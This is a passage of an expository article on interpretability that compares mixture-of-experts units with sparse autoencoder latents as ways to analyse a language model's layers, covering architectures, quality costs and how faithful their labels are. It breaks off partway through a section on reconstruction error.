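# Experts or sparse autoencoder latents as the units for analysing a language model

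## Mixture-of-experts layers, sparse autoencoders and the choice of a unit

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers, revises that list layer by layer, and uses the final version to make its prediction. Anyone who has the model's weights can look up every number it computes along the way (its activations), but it is much harder to work out what those numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this. Researchers usually break the network into parts, describe each part, and then explain the model's behaviour by how the parts interact. The kind of part they choose is their unit of analysis.

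In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. Experts are native units, meaning they are part of the trained model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train afterwards on the model's activations. It reconstructs those activations from a few entries, called latents, in a large learned dictionary. Experts and latents can both describe the same layer, so researchers who study an MoE model have to choose between them or work out how they relate.

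### The residual stream and its neurons

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write one layer's work as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the residual stream on entry to layer $l$. The attention update $\Delta r_{\text{attn}}$ brings in information from earlier tokens. The FFN update $\Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which handles each token on its own. In outline, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, passes the entries of the longer vector through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. Since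 the updates simply add up, a researcher can split the final state of the stream into the contributions of the separate layers.

Neurons seem the obvious unit of analysis, and some neurons in image models work well as units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in a vision network that detect curves, but adds that such clean cases seem rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. A researcher learns much less from seeing that it is active than from seeing that a monosemantic neuron, which responds to one concept, is active.

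The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean. In the smallest case that Elhage and colleagues studied, the network can store two features in a single number, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. If only the first is present, with strength 1, the number is 1; if only the second is present, it is −1. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, then recovers each feature correctly on the way out. If both are present at once, they cancel and the network recovers neither. Superposition is therefore useful when the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent and the two seldom occur together. In the experiments, superposition appeared only once the features were sparse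 enough. With two dimensions, the network arranged five sparse features as the corners of a pentagon.

Many features of language are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example, since people with a modest public presence probably appear in fewer than one token in a million. If a language model represents such features along overlapping directions, each neuron will overlap with several of them and fire for each. The evidence for this comes from small networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues were much less sure that the regular geometry found there would also appear in full-sized models.

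### Mixture-of-experts layers

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ smaller ones and adds a router, which decides which of them run. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, set out the standard procedure. The router holds one learned vector per expert. It takes the dot product of each of these with the token's vector $x$, which gives $N$ scores, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The $k$ experts with the highest weights run on the token and the rest do nothing. The layer's output is the weighted sum

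$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}(x)} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of $k$ chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the vector that expert $i$ produces, and $g_i$ is its router weight. In an MoE layer, $y$ is the FFN update. Some models rescale the $k$ surviving weights so that they again sum to one.

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B is a useful example because researchers have studied it with both kinds of unit. It has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in all. Each layer runs 8 experts per token and rescales their weights. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked the eight active experts by weight on each token at layer 30, then averaged the weights at each rank over a large body of text. The top-ranked expert averaged 0.231 and the eighth 0.074. The router thus spreads its weight fairly evenly, and on most tokens no single expert represents the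 whole layer.

Model builders adopted the design to save computation. The number of parameters grows with $N$, but the computation per token grows only with $k$, so a model can store a great deal that it seldom uses. Elhage and colleagues give the intuition that neurons for German need not run on French text. The design appeals to interpretability researchers because the model's own routing gives them eight integers per token and layer that identify which weights the model used.

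Each expert is a feed-forward network with its own neurons, so an MoE model has more than one kind of native unit. A researcher might analyse the whole expert, a neuron inside it or, in architectures designed for interpretability, an even smaller unit. "Expert unit" can refer to any of these, and results for one kind may not hold for another.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts from the superposition picture. If a layer's output really is a sum of a few active features out of a very large stock, it should be possible to learn the stock from examples. The version that Zhuo and colleagues trained works on the output $y$ of one MoE layer, in three steps. An encoder multiplies $y$ by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one score per latent. The TopK step keeps the $\kappa$ highest scores and sets all others to zero, along with any negative ones. A decoder multiplies the result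 by a second matrix and adds another bias, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{y}$:

$$f = \text{TopK}_\kappa(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the squared error small,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$$

while the language model itself stays fixed. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the matching entry of $f$ is how strongly that latent is active. Earlier autoencoders, including the one that Bricken and colleagues trained, had no TopK step. They added a penalty on the size of the activations to the loss instead, and Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, note its side effect: it suppresses the strength of the latents that ought to be active.

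In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the output has 2,048 entries and the dictionary has $2^{20}$ latents (just over a million), of which at most 100 are active on a token. The autoencoder's two matrices together hold about 4.3 billion weights, compared with about 30 billion in the whole language model. Zhuo and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 3.2 billion tokens, five-eighths of them ordinary pre-training text and the rest reasoning traces and instruction data. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that an auxiliary loss removes almost all dead latents, which are latents that stop activating altogether. Zhuo and colleagues also used this loss, and every latent was active at least once in a separate test of 1.5 billion tokens.

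Latents have no descriptions after training. To describe one, a person or another language model reads passages on which the latent is active, looks at which next tokens its direction makes more likely, and writes a short description. For example, a latent at layer 30 that is active only on the less-than-or-equal sign in a binary search is described as "Binary search loop condition".

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's output perfectly, and the part it misses is called the reconstruction error. Zhuo and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on layers 4, 30 and 46, which left 12.6%, 25.1% and 7.6% of the variance in those layers' outputs unexplained. An analysis in terms of latents can't explain what the model does with this error.

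The same vector $y$ can therefore be written as a sum over experts or over latents. The sum over experts is exact and consists of eight vectors weighted by the router. The sum over latents is approximate and consists of a fixed bias plus up to 100 dictionary directions. A latent always adds the same direction, in varying amounts, so a single phrase may be enough to describe it. An expert can produce a different vector for every token it receives, so describing it means describing a function.

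The transcoders studied in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) have an encoder, sparse latents and a decoder, like sparse autoencoders. Instead of reconstructing its own input, a transcoder takes a feed-forward layer's input and learns to predict that layer's output, which makes it a sparse approximation of the layer's computation.

### What a unit has to do

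Bricken and colleagues listed what they wanted from a good decomposition of a layer, and their conditions apply to experts as well as latents. A researcher should be able to describe the inputs on which a unit is active. The unit's effect on later layers should also make sense and agree with that description. Together, the units should explain a significant portion of what the layer does. The condition on effects makes a description testable. If a unit stands for Java code, switching it off should make the model worse at Java but not at French.

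The dispute over which unit to use is mostly about faithfulness, coverage and granularity. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Coverage is the share of a model's computation, or of the concepts it uses, that a set of units accounts for. Granularity is how finely a set of units divides what a layer does.

A choice of unit can easily do well on some of these criteria at the expense of the others. Treating the whole layer as one unit loses nothing in faithfulness or coverage, but an accurate description of that unit would have to mention everything the layer does. A dictionary with a separate latent for every common phrase would have entries that are easy to describe, but it would be far too long to use. Its divisions might also depend more on the size of the dictionary than on the model, since a latent in a small dictionary often splits into several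 narrower ones in a larger dictionary (feature splitting).

Coverage matters most to people who want guarantees. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features might make it possible to show that certain harmful behaviours, such as deliberate deception, play no part in the model. An incomplete list would not support that claim, even if every entry were clear.

### How the two approaches began

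Mixtures of experts (MoE) predate sparse autoencoders. Fedus and colleagues trace them to 1991 work by Robert Jacobs and others, in which each expert was an entire network. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues placed an MoE layer inside a recurrent language model, and in 2020 transformer builders began replacing feed-forward layers with MoE layers.

Early reports that experts specialise were by-products of other work. Shazeer's group examined a translation model with 2,048 experts in its layer and described three of them, which is only anecdotal evidence. One handled words to do with innovation, one handled the article "a" and one received synonyms of speed. In 2021 Mike Lewis and colleagues more systematically listed the tokens that most often came just before the position where an expert ran. For one expert these were "year", "years", "billion", "millions" and "tonnes". In 2022 Barret Zoph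 and colleagues found experts for punctuation, proper names and numbers, with clearer evidence in the encoder, which reads the input, than in the decoder, which writes the output. That was not encouraging for chat models, which generally have only a decoder. Fedus and colleagues also warned that token lists cannot show a specialisation that depends on context, because a token's vector already carries information from the surrounding text by the time it reaches an expert.

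Work on superposition gave the choice of unit a theoretical basis. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers could build models without superposition, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two approaches. They gave MoE models as an example of how the first approach might stay competitive. They argued that superposition is useful because a neuron devoted to one rare feature would be inactive most of the time. An MoE layer already avoids spending computation on inactive neurons, so they expected MoE models to have less superposition.

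A year later, several of the same people had given up on changing the architecture. Bricken and colleagues had trained models so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain the result with a toy case. Suppose four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together and each call for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Next-token training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The argument isn't specific to neurons, so in a layer with more jobs than experts, one would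 expect training to give several jobs to one expert.

Bricken and colleagues (2023) turned to sparse autoencoders, whose squared-error loss does not create the incentive towards polysemanticity that cross-entropy loss does. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and found latents that were more monosemantic than the neurons. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar result in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, first circulated in September 2023. Other groups soon applied the method to much larger models. To reduce the compute needed, Mudide and colleagues added a router, as in an MoE layer, that sends each activation vector to one of several small autoencoders.

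Researchers have since regained hope of finding readable units inside the model itself. Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that sparser small MoE networks are more monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues tested full-sized models and reported that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary feed-forward layers. They proposed the whole expert as the unit, partly because training an autoencoder for every layer takes so much compute. Others have returned to the approach that Bricken and colleagues abandoned and designed MoE layers whose experts are meant to be readable from the start.

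## Four kinds of expert unit and their cost in model quality

When researchers report whether a model's experts are readable, "expert" can mean a whole expert that the router selects, a single neuron inside an expert, a very small expert that the layer assembles from shared parts, or one fixed entry of the layer's output. Every MoE model has whole experts and neurons, but assembled experts and fixed output entries exist only in models that researchers designed to be readable.

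The comparison with latents depends on how many units of each kind a layer has, how many are active on a token, and whether two of them can write to the same output coordinate (an entry of the FFN update). If several units write to one coordinate, it holds their sum, and a researcher can't tell from that value what each unit contributed.

### Whole experts

A whole expert in an ordinary MoE layer is a feed-forward network that writes to the full width of the residual stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 of a layer's 128 experts run on each token. Each of the 8 produces a vector of 2,048 entries, and the layer's output is their weighted sum. Any two experts can therefore write to the same coordinates, and normally all 8 do.

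Experts vary widely in size. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary MoE model with 768 experts per layer, of which 38 run, and gave each expert 8 neurons. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 experts per layer, of which 2 run, and in one set of experiments gave each expert 2,048 neurons. An expert with 8 neurons can do far fewer things than one with 2,048, so evidence that small experts specialise is weak evidence that much larger ones do.

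### Neurons inside experts

Yang and colleagues analyse neurons instead of whole experts. They justify the choice with an identity that rewrites an MoE layer as one wide feed-forward network. Suppose each of the $N$ experts has $m$ neurons and the usual form

$$E_i(x) = V_i\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

where $U_i$ reads the token's vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each neuron, and $V_i$ writes the result. Set the router weight $g_i$ to zero for every expert that does not run. Since $g_i$ is a single number, it can move to the other side of $V_i$:

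$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,V_i\,\sigma(U_i x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\,z_i, \qquad z_i = g_i\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

Now place the matrices $V_i$ side by side and stack the vectors $z_i$ on top of each other:

$$y = \begin{bmatrix} V_1 & \cdots & V_N \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_N \end{bmatrix} = Vz$$

This exactly equals the output of a single feed-forward network with $Nm$ neurons, at most $km$ of which are non-zero on any token. The equality only requires each expert to end in a matrix multiplication, so it also holds for the gated neurons that many recent models use.

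The expression $Vz$ has the same form as the decoder of a sparse autoencoder. Like a latent, a neuron always writes in the same direction, which should make it easier to describe than a whole expert. Unlike a latent's activation, $z$ is computed by the model itself, so there is no reconstruction error. $z$ includes the router weight, so a neuron that responds strongly inside a low-weighted expert contributes little. Neurons can write to the same coordinates, whether or not they share an expert, because $V$ has many more columns than rows.

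An ordinary MoE layer is wide in this sense but only moderately sparse. The experts that don't run contribute zeros, but nearly every neuron inside a running expert is active, because common activation functions such as GELU almost never output exactly zero. Yang and colleagues also note that developers train the router only for prediction, which doesn't push it to favour experts whose activity is easy to read. Their architecture, MoE-X, changes both the activity inside experts and the routing.

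The first change is to use ReLU inside each expert, so that many neurons output exactly zero. The second is a router that prefers the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting active neurons directly would require running every expert, which defeats the purpose of an MoE layer, so MoE-X estimates the count from the weights. It treats the weights with which an expert's neurons read input entry $x_j$ as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. A neuron's value before the ReLU is then also normally distributed, with mean and variance

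$$\mu_h = \sum_j \mu_j x_j, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 x_j^2$$

and the expected number of active neurons in the expert is

$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The router gives each expert the score $-\mathrm{erf}(\mu_h / \sqrt{2}\sigma_h)$, which rises as the expected count falls, and then applies the usual top-$k$ and softmax steps. Here erf is the error function, a rescaled version of $\Phi$.

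This router scores each expert using only the expert's own reading weights, with no separate learned vector, so when training raises an expert's score it also pushes that expert towards sparser activity. The scores estimate sparsity well, as their correlation with the experts' measured number of active neurons was stronger than −0.95.

Yang and colleagues trained a version on chess games. Each layer had 16,384 neurons, 4,096 of them in the two experts that run on a given input. With GELU, about 4,091 neurons were non-zero on a typical input. ReLU with an ordinary router reduced that to about 313, and adding the new router reduced it to about 166, or 1% of the layer's neurons. That is the same order of magnitude as the 100 latents per token that Zhuo and colleagues allow in their autoencoders for Qwen3. In a small language model with the same design, neuron 457 of expert 2 is active on words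 for times of day, such as "evening" and "afternoon".

### Experts assembled from shared parts

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) keep the expert as the unit but give each layer so many experts that each one can be narrow. Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory. They calculate that an earlier design, with a million separate experts of one neuron each, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model whose residual stream has 2,048 entries. Their architecture, also called Monet, stores only 1,024 parts per layer, in two sets of 512. Each expert combines one part from each set, which gives $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ experts per layer.

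Park and colleagues tried two ways of dividing an expert into parts. In the horizontal version, one part reads and the other writes. Expert $(i, j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

so it uses reading part $i$ and writing part $j$, each with its own bias. In the vertical version, each part supplies half of the expert's neurons and writes half of the output coordinates, and each half of the output draws on the neurons of both parts. The experts are small in both versions. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, an expert has 16 neurons.

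The router scores the two sets separately. It has several heads (8 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model). Within a head, the weight of expert $(i, j)$ is the product of the weights of its parts, so a head that gives weight to $a$ parts of one set and $b$ of the other activates $ab$ experts. Monet estimates a threshold from statistics over many tokens instead of picking an exact top $k$, so the number of active experts varies by token. It also reuses each routing decision for four consecutive layers to save parameters and computation. Each expert number therefore refers to a pair of parts in each of four layers, which makes the unit less local than its small size suggests.

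Sharing parts has another consequence, which is easiest to see in how the layer does its arithmetic. Leaving out the biases, the horizontal version computes

$$y = \sum_{j} V_j \sum_{h} g^{(2)}_{hj} \sum_{i} g^{(1)}_{hi}\,\sigma(U_i x)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $g^{(1)}$ and $g^{(2)}$ are the weights of the reading and writing parts. The layer mixes the outputs of all the reading parts before any writing part acts on them, so the output of a single expert never appears as an intermediate result. One can still calculate what an expert contributes, because the sum splits exactly into one term per expert. But the terms aren't independent. Each part belongs to 512 experts, so a change to one part's weights alters all 512. Experts with the same writing part also write through the same matrix, and every expert writes across the full width of the output.

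Yang and colleagues suspect that this dependence is why Monet scored lower than both MoE-X and an ordinary MoE model in their chess tests. They argue that experts must function independently to be readable, and that experts whose router weights are tied together can't. They didn't test this explanation separately.

### Fixed output coordinates

In MoE-X and Monet, as in ordinary MoE models, every unit can write to every coordinate. Mankash and colleagues designed the Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) layer to remove that freedom. Each expert reads the whole token vector but may write only to its own fixed slice of the output. In their language models the residual stream has 768 entries and each layer has 768 experts, so each slice is a single coordinate. Expert $i$ multiplies the 768 input entries into 8 neurons, combines these into one number $u_i(x)$, and writes it to coordinate $i$:

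$$y_i = \begin{cases} g_i\,u_i(x) & \text{if } i \in \mathcal{A}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The router picks 38 experts per token, so 38 output coordinates receive a value and the other 730 are exactly zero. In this design, each expert and its output coordinate are the same unit. The name refers to the experts' slices, which sit side by side and together span the output, not to the width of any one expert.

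MoWE and an ordinary MoE layer can both be written as a wide network, $y = Vz$, with 6,144 neurons. They differ only in $V$, which is unrestricted in the ordinary layer but has one non-zero entry per column in MoWE, because each neuron feeds one coordinate. Mankash and colleagues prove that replacing MoWE's restricted $V$ with an unrestricted one gives back the standard MoE computation. Both designs route sparsely, so any difference in how readable their coordinates are has to come from where the experts write. In an automated test, MoWE's coordinates were much easier to describe than those of a comparable standard MoE model.

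Two experts are guaranteed to write to different places only if they are in the same layer. Coordinate 402 of layer 3 and coordinate 402 of layer 7 both add to entry 402 of the residual stream, and attention can mix entries. The 8 neurons of one expert can serve different purposes, since they share a single output number. MoWE also limits the number of units in a layer to the width of the model, so a layer with 768 coordinates can have at most 768 units. A sparse autoencoder for the same layer can have as many latents as a researcher is willing to train.

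| Unit | Example | Units per layer | Active per token | Can two units write to the same coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole expert | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | Yes |
| Neuron inside an expert | MoE-X (chess version) | 16,384 | about 166 | Yes |
| Expert assembled from shared parts | Monet | 262,144 | varies | Yes |
| Fixed output coordinate | MoWE | 768 | 38 | Not within a layer |

### Experts that belong to a dictionary

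Work on sparse autoencoders uses the word "expert" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with the four above. Mudide and colleagues use it for the small autoencoders that make up their routed dictionary, the Switch SAE. They trained the Switch SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a dense model that has no experts. The experts are parts of the dictionary, so a different training run or a different number of experts would divide the latents differently without changing GPT-2.

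A Switch SAE saves compute in the encoder. An ordinary autoencoder multiplies each vector by a matrix with one row per latent and then discards most of the results, while a Switch SAE does this only for one expert's latents. It often needed about a tenth of the training compute of a standard TopK autoencoder to reach the same reconstruction error. With the same total number of latents, however, it reconstructed the activations somewhat less well. Mudide and colleagues attribute this to duplication. Only one expert runs on each vector, so when a feature is useful on text routed to different experts, each of those experts has to learn its own copy. Between 5% and 10% of latents in the Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent), compared with none in the standard autoencoder.

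The method also worked less well on the outputs of feed-forward layers than on the residual stream. That matters for MoE models, because experts and latents are alternative descriptions of the feed-forward output. A researcher could in principle train a Switch SAE on an MoE model, but the SAE and the model would each have their own router and experts, and nothing in the method would make the SAE's correspond to the model's.

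### What the designs cost in prediction quality

Training a sparse autoencoder does not change the language model's predictions, and neither does analysing whole experts or their neurons in an MoE model that is already trained. MoE-X, Monet and MoWE constrain the model during training, so any loss in prediction quality affects every user of the model. The size of that loss depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

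Mankash and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, since they trained a dense model and a standard MoE model alongside MoWE. All three have 19 layers and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, half from scientific documents and half from source code. They measured quality by cross-entropy on held-out text, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better. Each figure is the mean of two training runs, and computation is in multiply–accumulate operations, each of which is one multiplication and one addition.

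| Model | Parameters | Operations per token | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.220 |

MoWE beats the dense model by 0.035 with almost the same computation per token. The two dense runs differ by 0.003 and the two MoWE runs by 0.001, so the gap is unlikely to come from random initialisation. But the dense baseline is weak. To match MoWE's computation, Mankash and colleagues gave it only 455 neurons per layer, fewer than the 768 dimensions of its residual stream, whereas GPT-2 has four times as many neurons per layer as residual stream dimensions. In a smaller pilot, a dense model with as many parameters as MoWE reached a lower training loss (2.83 against 2.96) with half the training tokens, though it needed twice the computation per token.

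The comparison with the standard MoE model is more relevant to a developer, who would probably choose between the two. MoWE's cross-entropy is 0.197 higher than the standard model's, which makes its perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) about 22% higher. It keeps only about 15% of the improvement that sparse routing brings over the dense model. Disjoint writing accounts for only part of this gap, because the standard model is also larger and uses more computation. It has 33% more parameters than MoWE, all of them in the larger writing matrices that its experts need to reach every coordinate. It uses about 22% more computation within the MoE layers, but only 3.3% more over the whole model, because attention and the final prediction step account for most of the total. Mankash and colleagues didn't train a standard MoE model with smaller experts, matched to MoWE on parameters and computation,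 which would show how much of the gap is due to disjoint writing itself.

MoWE's advantage over the dense model also depends on depth and long training. In the 10-layer pilot, the dense model was still ahead by 0.07 after 5 billion tokens. In the 19-layer runs, MoWE overtook the dense model after about 5.5 billion tokens. Widening the residual stream to 1,024 entries put MoWE further behind. It trailed by 0.32 after 3 billion tokens, but was catching up when the run ended. On a small synthetic task, however, dense, standard MoE and MoWE models predicted equally well. Disjoint writing may have done so little harm there because the task had only 32 hidden causes to keep apart and each layer had 32 experts.

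MoE-X seems to lose less quality. Yang and colleagues trained language models in two sizes and measured their perplexity (lower is better) on four text collections, with GPT-2 and the Switch Transformer, a standard MoE design, as baselines. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the small models scored 22.83 for GPT-2, 18.36 for Switch and 19.42 for MoE-X. The medium-sized models scored 17.19, 15.43 and 14.78, in the same order. MoE-X beat GPT-2 on all four collections at both sizes.

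Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that a readable design can match a dense model, but MoE-X is larger than the GPT-2 models it is compared with. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 354 million. The corresponding MoE-X models use 180 million and 555 million on each token, because they run two experts where GPT-2 has one feed-forward network, and they store more parameters than they use. One would expect a model that uses about 50% more parameters per token to predict better, whatever its design.

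The Switch Transformer is a fairer baseline, since it has the same number of experts and active parameters. The small MoE-X model was worse than Switch on three of the four collections, and at medium size each model won on two. The gap on OpenWebText at small size corresponds to about 0.06 in cross-entropy, less than a third of MoWE's gap to its standard MoE baseline. This comparison is rough because the data and model sizes differ, but it fits the designs, since MoE-X limits how many neurons are active but not where they can write, while MoWE limits where every neuron can write. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs for these models, so some of the wins and losses may be noise.

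Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models that use Meta's Llama architecture, training all of them on 100 billion tokens. They measured accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and similar abilities. The Monet models had 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters, and the dense models were slightly smaller, at 770 million, 1.3 billion and 3.8 billion. Both versions of Monet had lower average scores than the dense model at every size, with no worked examples in the prompt and with five. Vertical Monet was behind by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points and horizontal Monet by 1.7 to 3.2. At the largest size, with five examples, the averages were 56.7% for the dense model, 55.0% for vertical Monet and 53.5% for horizontal Monet.

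These are small losses, and Park and colleagues reasonably call the performance competitive. But there is little sign that the losses shrink with scale. With five examples in the prompt, the vertical version's deficit grew from 0.7 points in the smallest model to 1.7 in the largest. The comparison also lacks a standard MoE model trained on the same data, so it can't show how much quality Monet loses relative to the design developers would otherwise use.

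Monet also lacks the computational efficiency that made MoE layers popular. An ordinary MoE layer skips the experts that the router rejects, but Monet computes all 512 reading parts on every token and scales them by the router's weights. Park and colleagues report that the 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 8% more arithmetic per token than the dense model they compare it with. A developer who adopted Monet would get readable experts but lose accuracy and use more computation.

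## Faithfulness: whether the unit is part of the model's own computation

The main argument for using experts as units is that they are part of the model. Their outputs add up exactly to the layer's output, so an analysis in terms of experts has no reconstruction error. On this view, an analysis of experts describes what the model does, while an analysis of latents describes only an approximation of the model.

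The experts' outputs add up exactly to the layer's output, but this is limited evidence of faithfulness because many useless ways of dividing up a layer also give an exact sum. A description of an expert can also be wrong even though the expert is part of the model's own computation.

### What an exact sum can show

The sum over experts needs no extra training and gives the layer's output exactly, apart from rounding, for every input. We can only expect a sparse autoencoder to work well on activations similar to its training data.

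We can say exactly which vector an expert added to the residual stream, but any figure for how much it raised a word's score is an estimate. Before a model turns the final state of the stream into scores for the next token, it rescales that state by an amount that depends on its size, so one expert's effect on a score depends on what every other component added. Herbst and colleagues measure this effect with direct logit attribution, which replaces the rescaling with a linear approximation and ignores what later layers do with the expert's output.

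The exact sum can't be what makes experts good units, because any division of a layer that leaves nothing out has this property. For example, a layer of GPT-2 small, a dense model, has 3,072 neurons, which could be divided at random into 128 groups of 24. The output of a group is the sum, over its neurons, of each neuron's activation times the direction it writes in. The 128 group outputs add up exactly to the layer's output, so a description in terms of these groups has no reconstruction error either. But the groups are arbitrary, and nobody would expect to learn much by studying one of them.

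Experts differ from the random groups because the router runs only a few of them on each token. In GPT-2 nearly every neuron has a non-zero activation, so all 128 groups contribute to every token. In a Qwen3 layer, 120 of the 128 experts contribute exactly zero to a given token. Changing the feed-forward weights of those 120 experts in any way would leave the layer's output for that token the same. (Their router vectors do matter, since a higher score could have brought one of them into the top eight.) A researcher looking for the cause of a strange output on one token can therefore rule out about 94% of the layer's feed-forward weights immediately, which no shuffle of a dense layer's neurons would allow.

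The neurons in an expert also share a training history, because the expert's weights change only in response to the tokens that the router sends to it. Twenty-four neurons picked at random from GPT-2 don't share a history of this kind.

These two properties don't guarantee that an expert has a describable job. Imagine an MoE model whose router picks eight of 128 experts at random for each token. The expert outputs still add up exactly, the unselected experts still contribute zero, and each expert still learns only from its own tokens. But each expert now sees a random sample of all language, so it would probably become a general-purpose network. These experts are as much a part of their model's computation as Qwen3's experts are of its own. Whether an actual model's experts have roles that a person can describe is therefore an empirical question that the layer's arithmetic can't settle.

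### Real experts with wrong labels

To put the vectors in the exact sum into words, a researcher has to choose which tokens to look at and then summarise what they have in common, and can make mistakes at either step.

Choosing the tokens is harder for an expert than for a latent, because an expert has no single activation value. The router weight is a poor substitute. As Herbst and colleagues point out, the router may select an expert that then produces a vector close to zero. They measure an expert's activity on a token by the length of the vector it contributes,

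$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

and give each passage of text the highest value that the expert reaches on any token in it. A language model then reads the 20 top-scoring passages, along with the three tokens that the expert promotes most strongly at its peaks, and writes a one-sentence hypothesis about the expert's role.

This is a sensible procedure, but 20 passages are a tiny sample of the text an expert processes. If the tokens were spread evenly, each expert in Qwen3 would run on 62,500 tokens in every million. A label that fits the 20 strongest cases may not fit the ordinary ones. Zhuo and colleagues had this problem when labelling latents, because the passages on which a latent was most active were often so similar that the labelling model described a surface pattern they shared. They therefore showed the labelling model five of the strongest passages and five chosen at random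 from the rest.

The length of an expert's output vector can also mislead, because experts' outputs can partly cancel. If two experts contributed the vectors (10, 0) and (−9, 0) to the same token, both would count as highly active, but together they would add only (1, 0).

Summarising also loses information. Zhuo and colleagues label whole experts by collecting descriptions of the latents that each expert mainly drives, counting the words in them, and asking GPT-5.5 to name the expert's responsibility in at most nine words. If the themes don't all fit, they instruct GPT-5.5 to keep the heaviest and drop the rest. The label for an expert with many minor roles will therefore omit them.

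An expert's label can be incomplete, as with expert 72 in layer 30 of Qwen3. Ranked by router weight, the words that reach this expert most are uninformative function words such as "the", "and" and "of". Zhuo and colleagues got a more informative list by removing the five most common function words and favouring tokens distinctive of the expert. But a second theme, algorithms and data structures, was still barely visible in that list. It became clear only from the latents, because the relevant ones are active at particular positions within an algorithm, often on symbols that mean little out of context. The latents also pointed to exercise and health. A researcher with only the token list could easily have called this a health expert, which would have correctly described a real part of the model but missed much of what that part does.

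Herbst and colleagues are the strongest advocates of using the whole expert as a unit, but they recommend treating an expert's label as tentative and checking it, for example by switching the expert off. A short description can hide the influence of the prompt, quirks of the dataset and interactions between experts.

Latents can have wrong labels too, so an analysis based on latents can have errors from both the reconstruction and the labels. Using experts removes only the reconstruction error, and it may make the labels worse, since an expert is harder to describe than a latent.

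### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

The simplest measure of an autoencoder's reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

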